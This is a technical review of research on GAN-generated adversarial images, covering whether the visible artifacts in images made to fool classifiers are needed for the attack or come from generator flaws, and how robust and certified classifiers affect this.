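Once the image fools the classifier by a wide margin, the push to fool it falls to a twentieth of its original strength. The push for realism also weakens, but it is then seven times as strong as the push to fool. With a plain sum, both would stay at a strength of 1.

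The full formula also contains a number κ, which lets the attacker ask for a larger margin before the reward fades. Dunn and colleagues set it to zero. (Their printed formula subtracts κ from the fooling loss, although their description of its effect requires adding it. At zero this makes no difference.)

The product stops training from making an artifact ever stronger, but it doesn't necessarily remove the artifact. For the invented blob, the product is lowest at a brightness of about 0.4, almost exactly where the sum was lowest. The close match is a coincidence of the numbers, but training with the product would still leave the blob in place, just as training with the sum would.

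Applying s to the realism loss also causes a problem, because a Wasserstein discriminator's scores have no natural zero. Adding 4 to every score, for real and generated images alike, leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged but lowers the generator's realism loss by 4, from 1 to −3 in the example. With a fooling loss of 2, the push for realism would then be only 0.2, compared with 1.05 for fooling the classifier, even though the image is as realistic as before. If the scores drifted in this way during training, training would put little pressure on the generator to remove its artifacts.

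Even with these changes, one goal could dominate. Dunn and colleagues report that the classifier soon got almost 100% of the generated images wrong, but the images were noticeably unrealistic. They therefore introduced an attack rate, the probability that a training step uses the finetuning loss rather than the realism loss alone. For handwritten digits they set the rate to 0.1, so about 4,500 of 45,000 steps would reward fooling the classifier, and the rest would give the generator a chance to make its images realistic again.

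In the first version of their paper, Dunn and colleagues say that raising the attack rate could bring the share of adversarial images close to 100% but make the images less realistic. They describe this as anecdotal and leave measuring the trade-off to future work. Their observation is still some of the most direct evidence that the fooling loss damages images, since the same generator produces worse ones when it spends more of its training on fooling the classifier. But neither this observation nor a measured trade-off would show whether the damage consists of artifacts that fool the classifier or of side effects.

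### A short run on photographs

In the second version, Dunn and colleagues also applied their method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from BigGAN, then the leading generator for this collection, and attacked ResNet-152, a standard photograph classifier. Within 40 steps of finetuning, the generator fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time when any wrong answer counted as a success. Training BigGAN from scratch had taken about 100,000 steps.

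Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. It typically took around 100 steps before the classifier assigned more than 10% of the images to the chosen class. By then the Inception Score, the usual measure of image quality, had typically fallen from 70 to 12. The score comes from running a separate classifier on the generated images, and it is high when that classifier is confident about each image and its answers vary widely across the set. BigGAN's original score was well above the 52 that the best generators had reached in mid-2018, and the finetuned score was about the level of the best in mid-2017.

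The drop in Inception Score may overstate the visible damage, because the score comes from a classifier rather than from people. Images trained to mislead one classifier can also mislead another, which could lower the score without making the images look worse. In the experiments with handwritten digits, between 1.3% and 67.8% of the images made to fool one classifier also fooled another, depending on the pair. The photographs printed in the paper don't show how bad a typical image looked, because the authors selected them from the successful attacks.

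Dunn and colleagues speculate that much longer finetuning would recover some of the lost realism, as the discriminator learned to correct the new flaws. This is plausible, because 100 steps gives the discriminator very little time to adapt. But they did not run the longer training, and if their argument about a stuck artifact is right, some flaws would probably survive it.

The two ideas are compatible if longer training removes only some of the flaws. Because the fooling loss rewards only flaws that help fool the classifier, those could remain indefinitely, while the discriminator's signal should gradually remove the rest. Flaws that disappeared with more training while the attack kept working would be mostly side effects, though some would have helped the attack until the generator learned to replace them. Flaws that persisted would be worth testing as possible causes of the classifier's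 mistakes, although some would be ordinary defects that BigGAN had before finetuning.

### Penalising distance from the original images

Wang and colleagues' AT-GAN handles the conflict differently, by dropping the discriminator after ordinary training. A copy of the generator is then trained to fool the target classifier, with a penalty for differences between its images and those the original generator produces from the same noise and label.

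The total loss is αL_d + βL_a. L_a measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. L_d is the l2 distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image with some random noise added. For handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1.

This plain weighted sum worked well as an attack. In the first version of the paper, its success rate was between 98.5% and 99.9% against four classifiers with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the copy starts from a trained generator, as in adversarial finetuning. Another is that L_a levels off as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong answer, so going further gains little. A third is that the original generator's images stay fixed throughout, whereas a discriminator changes as it trains.

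However, distance is a poor measure of realism. Suppose a 1 is drawn as a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, a distance of √40, or about 6.3. Adding a white blob of four pixels gives a distance of √4 = 2. Only the shifted 1 looks natural, but L_d penalises it about three times as much as the blob. A discriminator trained on enough real digits would penalise the blob more. If both changes fooled the classifier equally well, AT-GAN's loss would be lower for the image with the artifact.

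In the later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the copy's distribution of images approaches the original's as the largest value of L_d goes to zero. But at zero distance and without the added noise, the copy would produce the same images as the original and fool the classifier no more often. In their experiments the images moved considerably, by an average distance of 4.4 against one ordinary classifier, roughly three times the typical size of a perturbation attack.

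Much of that distance may come from the noise. Wang and colleagues added it to smooth the adversarial images, and let it change up to 200 of the 784 pixels by as much as 0.5 each. Noise at those limits would have an l2 size of about 7.1, more than enough to explain the average distance of 4.4. They also report that the adversarial digits differ from the originals mainly in the background, and attribute this to the added noise.

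The loss function rewards a speckled background in these digits, so the speckles are not a sign that training failed. They may not be needed to fool the classifier either, though they could still contribute, since the copy might learn to arrange them in patterns that raise the margin. Replacing them with plain black and running the classifier again would show whether they contribute.

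## Flaws that generators produce without being trained to fool anything

GANs make flawed images even when they are trained only for realism. Researchers have traced some of these flaws to specific parts of a generator's design and removed them by changing those parts. If the artifacts in adversarial images have similar causes, a better generator might fool the same classifier without visible artifacts.

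### Checkerboard patterns

Many generators build an image from a small grid of numbers by enlarging it several times. They commonly enlarge it by transposed convolution, in which each point of the small grid adds a square block of weighted values to the larger one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that these blocks often overlap unevenly.

Suppose each square is three pixels wide and the squares start two pixels apart. Along a row, the pixels alternately receive values from two squares and from one. In two dimensions, some pixels receive values from four squares and others from only one, which tends to produce a checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels. The overlap is uneven whenever the width of the squares is not a multiple of the distance between their starting points.

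Training could find weights that cancel the checkerboard pattern, but in practice it rarely cancels it completely. Odena and colleagues found that transposed convolution produced the pattern even in images from untrained generators with random weights. When they instead enlarged the grid by copying each value into the neighbouring cells and then applied an ordinary convolution, there was no checkerboard before or after training. The same change removed the pattern from networks that repaint photographs in an artist's style, which are not GANs. The pattern is therefore a design flaw that training fails to correct, and it arises without any target classifier.

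The discriminator can also cause a checkerboard. The generator's training signal passes back through the discriminator's layers, and if the first layer moves across the image two pixels at a time, some pixels receive a much stronger signal than their neighbours. One of their GANs produced strong checkerboards with such a layer, but only very mild ones when the layer moved one pixel at a time.

A target classifier with the same kind of layer would also be more sensitive to some pixels than to others. Odena and colleagues suggest that this could make adversarial examples worse, but did not investigate it. If they are right, a generator's checkerboard, though a design flaw, could accidentally help to fool the classifier by landing on its most sensitive pixels.

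The generator that Dunn and colleagues used for handwritten digits has this uneven overlap. Its squares are five wide and start two apart, so some points receive nine contributions and others four. Its last layer then calculates each pixel from all the values in the previous layer, so the unevenness might disappear or become a less regular flaw.

### Blobs that the generator needs

StyleGAN is a generator known for its realistic faces. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) reports blobs resembling water droplets in most StyleGAN images. Even when the finished image had no obvious droplet, there was one in the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers it calculates while making the image.

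Karras and colleagues traced the droplets to a step that rescales each feature map to a standard average and spread, which erases information about the maps' relative strengths. They hypothesise that the generator gets around this by adding a large spike at one point.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could work. Suppose a feature map has 4,096 values with a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling leaves them unchanged. If the generator adds a spike of 640 at one point, the standard deviation rises to about 10, so rescaling shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size. The generator can control the strength of the other values by changing the height of the spike, but the spike may show up in the image as a blob.

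When the researchers removed the rescaling step, the droplets disappeared completely. They also found that the droplet fails to form in perhaps 0.1% of StyleGAN's images, and that these images are severely corrupted. In the example they print, the facial features become too strong in the feature maps and several stray droplets form later. They conclude that the generator "fully relies" on the droplet. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the artifacts to the architecture, which it says promotes the escalation of some values inside the network.

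The droplet is thus necessary for this generator, but a different design can avoid it. StyleGAN2, the redesigned version, bases the rescaling on the expected spread of the values rather than their actual spread, so a spike no longer affects the rest of the map. This removed the droplets and barely changed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which went from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of real and generated images inside a separate classifier, and lower is better.

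However, the generator needs the droplet only while it is making the image. Painting over the droplet in the finished picture would not corrupt the face, and it might not change a classifier's answer. An artifact that the generator needs to make an image can therefore be unnecessary for fooling a classifier.

This also complicates the idea that artifacts which survive long training probably help to fool the classifier. Karras and colleagues find the droplets puzzling because the discriminator should be able to detect them. If their explanation is right, a small step towards removing a droplet would damage the whole face, so the droplet survives training. Dunn and colleagues describe a similar stuck artifact, but the droplets appear without a target classifier.

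### A hidden signal that resembles an attack

A CycleGAN has two generators that translate images back and forth between two collections. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The training rewarded the generators for producing realistic images and for turning a photograph into a map and back without changing it.

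Turning a photograph into a map and back should not reproduce it perfectly, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. But the second generator restored details that did not seem to be in the map, such as black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked plain.

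To find out how the pattern worked, they added random noise to the map. Noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more gradually across the image had little effect. The information was therefore mostly in the fine pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

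Part of the pattern was unnecessary. When the researchers edited a tree into a photograph, the map changed far beyond the tree's location, but the second generator still restored the tree after they masked the distant changes.

Chu and colleagues compare this process to an adversarial attack. By faintly changing almost any map, they could make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice. They argue that training does the same thing continually, as the first generator learns to make maps that force the second to output the desired photograph. The attack needed smaller changes as training went on, which suggests that the second generator was learning to respond to the hidden signal.

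A target classifier stays fixed, so it cannot adapt to the generator in this way. But ordinary classifiers already respond strongly to small perturbations, and a generator trained to fool one could plausibly learn a similar signal. Speckles in the background of a digit might then be what fools the classifier, even though they look like poor drawing. CycleGAN shows that such a signal can be almost invisible, which is some reason to think visible artifacts are avoidable.

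### Flaws that separately trained GANs share

Pathak and Dufour investigated whether GANs with the same design develop the same flaws when trained from different random starts. They define an artifact as any property that distinguishes generated images from real ones, visible or not. To find artifacts, they trained detectors, which are classifiers that label images as real or generated. A detector is separate from the discriminator and trains on images from finished generators.

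They began with ordinary GANs, using a small, older design called DCGAN for handwritten digits and StyleGAN2 for faces. For digits, a detector trained on one generator's images also worked well on images from other generators. For faces, the detectors needed training images from several generators. When trained on images from 15, detectors based on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, caught 99.3% of the images from generators not used in training. The GANs had therefore failed in similar ways, even though none had been trained to fool a classifier.

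Next, they trained new face GANs from scratch with a small added reward for fooling one of the detectors. They then trained new detectors on the new GANs' images and repeated the process, so that each round's GANs had to fool a detector from every earlier round. The table gives the results for detectors and GANs that had not trained on each other.

| Round | Images caught by the previous round's detectors | Images caught by new detectors | Average FID |
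|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GANs) | – | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The new GANs easily fooled the old detectors, but they had new artifacts, again shared with other GANs from the same round. Pathak and Dufour conclude that artifacts appear in a rough order. When training rules out one set, generators produce another, which is largely the same for all of them.

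Another interpretation is that the new GANs add a faint pattern that the old detectors mistake for a sign of a real image, and the new detectors learn to spot that pattern. In that case, the new artifacts themselves would fool the old detectors. Both interpretations fit the finding that detectors from round 1 caught almost none of the original GANs' images. To decide between them, researchers could remove the new artifacts from some images and run the old detectors on those images again.

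The researchers also trained GANs to fool only the most recent detectors. These GANs alternated between two sets of artifacts, so detectors from two rounds earlier could catch them again. We should expect this under either interpretation, because the original GANs' images already fooled the round 1 detectors, so the round 2 GANs could succeed by going back to the original artifacts.

The steady FID suggests that fooling the detectors did not make the faces worse, and Pathak and Dufour saw no decline when they looked at the images. FID alone would be weak evidence, because Karras and colleagues show two generators of cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53, even though one produced cat-shaped animals more often.

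The artifacts that mattered depended on the detector. GANs trained to fool one ResNet-50 detector also fooled other ResNet-50 detectors, which caught only 5% of their images. Inception-v3 detectors still caught 51% on average. The artifacts that matter may also depend on the target classifier.

The small GANs for handwritten digits did much worse. With a large enough reward, they fooled the detector they trained against but not other detectors, and their images collapsed into near-identical strokes. Much of the research on adversarial images also uses digits and small generators, so some of the visible damage in those images might come from the generators' limitations. But Pathak and Dufour changed both the dataset and the generator, so their results don't show which one caused the difference.

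Fooling a detector is also a different task from fooling a digit classifier. A generator can fool a detector by making more realistic images, but making a 3 more realistic does not help get a classifier to label it an 8. The ease with which StyleGAN2 fooled the detectors may therefore be weak evidence of how much image quality a generator must lose to fool a target classifier.

### Searching a finished generator

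Song and colleagues left the generator's weights unchanged. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to reduce the loss L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

- L₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class the attacker wants.
- L₁ is a penalty for moving any of the noise values more than a small distance ε from where it started.
- L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended label.

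For handwritten digits, they set ε to 0.1 and λ₂ to zero, so the auxiliary classifier had no influence on the search. The discriminator had no influence either, because it is not part of the loss. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting noise kept the digits realistic and readable.

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with the near-linearity argument that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for small perturbations, but they apply it to the noise values instead of the pixels. They also argue that when the classifier's answer differs from the intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. This second argument relies on strong assumptions, and it covers only which digit the generator draws, not whether the digit has artifacts.

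The search continued until the classifier gave a wrong answer, so the success rate was the share of images in which people saw the intended label. This rate was 86.6% and 88.8% against two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, and 85.2% against an adversarially trained one. It was 84.2% for photographs of house numbers and 91.1% for celebrity faces, which the classifier had to label as male or female.

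For comparison, Song and colleagues perturbed real digits strongly enough to reach similar success rates against the two certified classifiers. People picked out those images from a pair 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, so they were more conspicuous than the digits found by search, which people picked out 77–78% of the time. But Song and colleagues did not run the same test on random images from their generator. If people could pick those out only 55% of the time, the search must have favoured flawed images, but if they could do so about 77% of the time, the search did not make the images look any worse.

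A search could favour flawed images in two ways. First, the classifier may make more mistakes on them. Suppose 5% of a generator's images have a smudge, and the classifier misclassifies 20% of the smudged images but only 0.5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would misclassify 100 smudged ones and about 48 clean ones. Two thirds of the images that fool the classifier would then have a smudge, compared with 5% of all images. Even so, the smudge might not cause the errors, because noise that produces a smudge might also produce a misshapen stroke.

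A search can also move to noise values that almost never came up in training, where the generator hasn't learned to produce good images. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) demonstrated this in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*. They searched a ready-made logo generator for images that traffic-sign recognition systems would mistake for signs. A person would see only a logo, so the correct answer was that there was no sign.

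When they searched only for logos that fooled the system, the results looked artificial. They then added a penalty based on the average μ and standard deviation σ of the noise values:

penalty = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

In training, the noise values come from a distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a penalty of zero. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 would raise the penalty to about 0.81. When the search included this penalty, the logos looked about as natural as the generator's ordinary ones and still fooled the systems. The artificial look was therefore avoidable, and probably a side effect of using unusual noise.

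Kotuliak and colleagues call the adversarial images indistinguishable from the generators' other outputs, but they base this on their own comparison of sample images rather than a test with human judges. Flaws are also harder to notice in logos, since an odd shape in an invented logo may look like part of the design. The penalty applies only to the average and spread of the noise, so a search could still favour unusual combinations of values that produce flaws.

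The penalty didn't prevent the attack from working. Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded 67% and 76% of the time against two of the systems, but only 5% against the third. The systems also often mistook nine adversarial logos for signs when the logos were printed and photographed from six positions, but they never detected two ordinary logos. Since many of the adversarial logos still worked in photographs, they probably relied on broad shapes and colours rather than faint pixel patterns.

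### The same generator before and after finetuning

Dunn and colleagues' comparison of handwritten digits before and after adversarial finetuning is more direct. The figures cover only images where the target classifier's answer differed from the intended label.

| Test | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the intended digit | 66% | 80% |
| Judges failed to pick out the generated image among ten | 53% | 50% |

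Both generators fell far short of the 90% that perfectly realistic images would reach, and by nearly the same amount. The first version of the paper describes the images generated before finetuning as less realistic, but the figures show that they were slightly more realistic. The second version says that finetuning "roughly maintains" realism, which fits the figures better.

The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 judges for each intended digit, each generator received about 1,000 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. The 14-point difference in how often people saw the intended digit is much too large to be due to chance.

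This is some of the best evidence that ordinary GAN training causes many of the visible flaws. Judges could often identify images from a generator that had not been trained against the classifier, and finetuning did not make its fooling images noticeably worse. A comparison with the search method also supports this. When choosing between a generated digit and a real one, people took the generated one for real 24% of the time after finetuning, and 21.8% of the time in Song and colleagues' search experiment on the same certified defence. The two experiments used different generators and judges, so the small difference between these rates means little.

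However, the few images that the classifier misclassified before finetuning may have been among the generator's worst, which would hide any damage that finetuning did to typical images. The table shows two situations that would give the same published results, using invented figures for random images.

| How often judges fail to pick out the image | If finetuning does no damage | If finetuning does damage |
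|---|---|---|
| Random images before finetuning | 53% | 75% |
| Misread images before finetuning | 53% | 53% |
| Misread images after finetuning | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, the generator's images are equally flawed whether or not they fool the classifier. In the right-hand column, its typical images are much better than the few that the classifier misclassifies, and finetuning makes typical images as bad as those few. Showing judges random images from the generator before finetuning would distinguish the two cases.

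Wrongly drawn digits, which were more common before finetuning, also complicate the comparison. Clear, realistic drawings of the wrong digit would raise the realism figure without fooling the classifier, while illegible ones would lower that figure.

### Why the most visible flaws may not matter most

Human judges can only report flaws they notice. Dunn and colleagues suspected that flaws are easier to notice in plain digits than in richer images, as did the referee of Song and colleagues' paper. People may have identified the heavily perturbed digits by their fuzzy backgrounds, even if the digits themselves looked normal.

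A classifier's response to a flaw doesn't have to depend on how visible the flaw is. Suppose one pixel is 0.2 brighter than it should be. People would notice it against the plain black background of a digit, but not in a photograph of gravel. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the extra brightness would change the score by 0.2 times that pixel's weight in both images. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they also calculate their scores from pixel values alone.

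In CycleGAN's maps, a pattern too faint for people to notice determined much of the reconstructed photograph. A clean-looking photograph that fools a classifier could therefore contain artifacts that cause the misclassification, and a conspicuous blob beside a digit might have no effect on the classifier.

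## Whether robust classifiers force visible flaws

Ordinary GAN training explains many visible flaws, but even a very good generator might need artifacts to fool a robust classifier. A classifier is robust if small perturbations to an image rarely or never change its answer.

### The argument from a proved guarantee

In their main experiment, Dunn and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that is certified on 94.2% of the MNIST test images. For each of these images, the classifier is guaranteed to give the right answer even if every pixel changes by up to 0.1.

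The argument that artifacts are needed has three steps.

1. No image within 0.1 of a certified digit fools the classifier.
2. An image that fools it must therefore differ from every certified digit by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel.
3. Larger changes are easier to see, so the image will look flawed.

Some evidence supports the third step. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at detecting weak perturbations but much better once each pixel could change by 8/255, or about 0.03.

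Dunn and colleagues also attacked an ordinary digit classifier with no guarantee, and their results fit the argument.

| Target classifier | People saw the intended digit | Judges failed to pick out the generated image among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% |

The images that fooled the certified classifier were less realistic than those that fooled the ordinary one, and they more often showed the wrong digit. Only 2.7% of the images made to fool the ordinary classifier also fooled the certified one, so the generator had to fool it in a different way.

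However, both sets of images fell far short of the 90% expected of perfectly realistic digits, by 40 points against the certified classifier and by 30 points against the ordinary one. Even if the guarantee caused the whole 10-point difference, it would explain only a quarter of the 40-point shortfall.

The two classifiers also have different architectures, which could account for some of the difference. The certified classifier may make its mistakes on odd-looking digits, as its errors before finetuning suggest.

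### Why distance does not imply a flaw

An image can fall outside the guarantee after a change people would barely notice, such as brightening a single pixel by 0.2. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 stays within the guarantee, although it would turn the black background visibly grey. The guarantee leaves open whether the single-pixel change would fool the classifier.

New digits without visible flaws also lie far from every training image. The ten realistic-looking digits that Dunn and colleagues measured were at least 0.838 from every training image in the l-infinity norm, over eight times the guaranteed distance. A single pixel can easily differ by that much when the edge of a stroke shifts slightly, as it would if the same person wrote a 3 twice.

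Dunn and colleagues picked these ten images by hand, so the images don't show how often the generator produces clean digits. But one clean digit that fools the classifier would be enough to show that distance doesn't require an artifact.

Real images can provide such cases without a generator. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "natural adversarial samples" for unaltered images that a classifier gets wrong. The certified digit classifier has no guarantee for 5.8% of real test digits, and it may misclassify some of them.

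Robust classifiers misclassify some ordinary photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four leading robust classifiers, which correctly labelled between 71.0% and 79.7% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the remaining photographs probably have debatable official labels. But if a classifier gets even one clear photograph wrong, then an image can fool that classifier without visible artifacts. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer might still find no real photograph that produces it.

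A large change can also be hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked photograph classifiers with a certified defence called randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

L − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

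- L rises as the classifier moves towards a confident wrong answer.
- C(δ) measures the average change in each colour.
- TV(δ), the total variation, measures how sharply the perturbation differs between neighbouring pixels.
- D(δ) measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ from one another.

The λs set the strength of each penalty. The formula doesn't directly limit how much a pixel can change, so the attack can gradually lighten or darken broad areas of a photograph. A version that made only grey changes succeeded on 98.5% of the images it attacked, and a less restricted version succeeded on all of them.

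The classifier often gave these wrong answers with a strong guarantee. In one setting, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.22 around the attacked images and 0.14 around natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the perturbations as natural-looking but do not report a test with human judges. If the perturbations do look natural, the third step of the argument holds for noise-like perturbations but not for smooth shading.

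The first step can also fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that guaranteeing a classifier's answer within a given range of changes helps only if the correct label stays the same throughout that range. They tested a digit classifier with a guarantee of 0.4 around 87% of test digits. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to change which digit people saw, and succeeded for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 because it kept its original answer, as guaranteed.

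These digits probably don't look clean, because a white pixel can fade only to a brightness of 0.6, which would leave a faint trace of the old stroke. Tramèr and colleagues also made digits by changing about 26 pixels on average by any amount, for example by erasing part of an 8 to leave a 3. When this changed what people saw, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 80% of the time and five robust ones only 27% to 58% of the time, so the robust classifiers were easier to fool with this kind of change. The researchers did not test whether the digits looked realistic, but a digit with a cleanly erased stroke could easily pass for handwriting.

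They also prove that building a distance measure that fixes this problem is as hard as solving the whole classification problem. Such a measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify an image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Which features an attack has to change

Making a classifier robust can also change which kind of alteration fools it most easily. In a later paper, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), some of the researchers who developed adversarial finetuning tested this on photographs. They altered the numbers inside a trained BigGAN generator as it made an image. The generator's early layers control broad features, such as the shape of a building, and its later layers control fine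 ones, such as the texture of a brick.

For each image, they chose a wrong class at random and searched for changes to the layers' outputs that would make the classifier choose that class. They scaled each change by how much that output normally varies. The search began with a tight limit on the total size of the changes and loosened it slightly at every step, so it tended to find small changes first. They ran the search on all the layers together, then separately on the first six, middle six and last six.

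Five judges checked the images. The researchers discarded an original image if most judges did not see the intended class in it. Those who had accepted the original then voted on whether the altered image still showed the same class. In a typical test, the judges rejected 53 of 192 originals, so BigGAN often fails even without an attack.

The table gives the average size of the changes needed to fool each classifier. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because changes of equal size can have different effects in different layers.

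| Classifier | All layers | First six (broad features) | Middle six | Last six (fine features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Ordinary EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Robust ResNet50, trained on l2 perturbations | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Robust ResNet50, trained on l-infinity perturbations | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

When the attack could alter only fine features, it needed changes 14 to 19 times as large against the robust ResNet50s as against the ordinary one. The paper's discussion calls these magnitudes "lower", but its table and graphs show they are higher. When the attack could alter only broad features, it needed changes about a third as large.

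The robust networks don't have the higher figure in every column, so robustness doesn't simply make a classifier harder to fool. Their lower accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. They label about 55% to 58% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet50, but a generally weaker classifier should be easier to fool with fine changes too.

Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on fine features such as texture. Training against small pixel changes teaches a classifier to ignore those features, so it relies more on broad ones, which can be just as unreliable. For instance, a classifier might identify an object by the colour of the background.

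Broad changes to an image need not look like flaws, which weakens the case that artifacts are unavoidable. To make one classifier label a volcano as a goldfish, the attack darkened the sky, added erupting lava, put a rocky outcrop in the foreground and made finer changes to the texture. Real photographs of volcanoes can have dark skies, lava and rocks.

But when the attack could alter every layer, it still needed larger changes against the robust ResNet50s, about 35 compared with 4.2. The judges also identified what each image showed without rating whether it looked real, and a broad change can deform an object as easily as darken a sky. The experiment therefore shows which features the attack had to alter, but not whether it could alter them without visible flaws.

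The pattern was different for handwritten digits. A robust digit classifier was harder to fool with fine changes than an ordinary one, but about as easy to fool with broad ones. Dunn and colleagues attribute this to digit images being simple and low-resolution, which leaves less difference between broad and fine features. An attacker who reshapes whole strokes may therefore not need larger changes to fool the robust classifier.

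### Features of the wrong class

Perturbation attacks on robust classifiers often add features that people recognise. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes attacks on a digit classifier trained to resist perturbations. The classifier stayed accurate until the attack's l2 limit reached about 4. By then, the attack was erasing part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle-left of an 8 to make a 3. Some meaningless pixel patterns remained.

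The same thing happens with photographs. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust and ordinary networks to design perturbations, then showed people each altered image for a fifth of a second. The largest perturbations had an l2 size of 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. With one robust network's perturbations, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing among nine options. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

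*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards better images, because the classifier's gradients tend to produce recognisable features of the chosen class.

A feature of the wrong class is an artifact only if people still see the intended class in the image and real images of that class don't have the feature. The table shows how this applies to a generated 9 that the classifier labels as a 4.

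| Change to the 9 | What people see | What the change is |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the loop is gone | A 4 | A changed label, so the classifier is right |
| The top of the loop has faded to a patchy grey | A 9 with a damaged loop | An artifact |
| The loop has a small gap, as in hurried handwriting | An ordinary 9 | Natural variation |

Gaziv and colleagues found that changing people's answers about a photograph typically took a perturbation about twice as strong as the one needed to change a similar robust network's answers to the same extent. At strengths in between, many images would fool the network while people still saw the original class. If the perturbation works by drawing a dog into the photograph, these images would contain a partly drawn dog. This is some of the best evidence that a robust classifier can make visible artifacts necessary, at least for an attack that has to start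 from a given photograph. A generator doesn't have that constraint, because it can choose a different image.

Researchers can easily mistake a changed label for a successful attack when the attack has also changed what the image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 small photographs that a highly robust classifier got wrong after an attack. The researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The other 1,902 still showed the original object, so most of the attacks fooled the classifier. The only judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4.

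*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases from an attack on a combination of networks. Perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain. People at a lecture agreed with the attacker's labels when choosing from a short list of classes. Standard benchmarks would count both images as failures of the classifier.

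Features of the wrong class can also appear in photographs without visible flaws. Collins and colleagues observe that natural adversarial samples often contain elements of the class that the classifier wrongly assigns. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat sitting on a piano as "piano", partly because the piano is really there.

Collins and colleagues used this idea to guide a diffusion model towards images that combine features of two classes. They also ran the target classifier on several transformed copies of each image, because cropping or rotating an image tends to disrupt faint adversarial patterns. This made visible features of the wrong class more common. By FID, their images were closer to real photographs that classifiers mislabel than images made by guiding the model with the target classifier alone. Robust training may also make visible features of the wrong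 class more common, since it too stops faint patterns from working.

In the most direct recent test of GAN images against robust classifiers, Reznik and colleagues searched BigGAN's inputs for images that two such classifiers labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels for a total of 1,008 images. Each person agreed with the majority of the other people who saw the same image about 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

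The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. But none of the four did much better than the others. Each gave the wrong answer on many images that people classified consistently, including images on which all ten viewers agreed.

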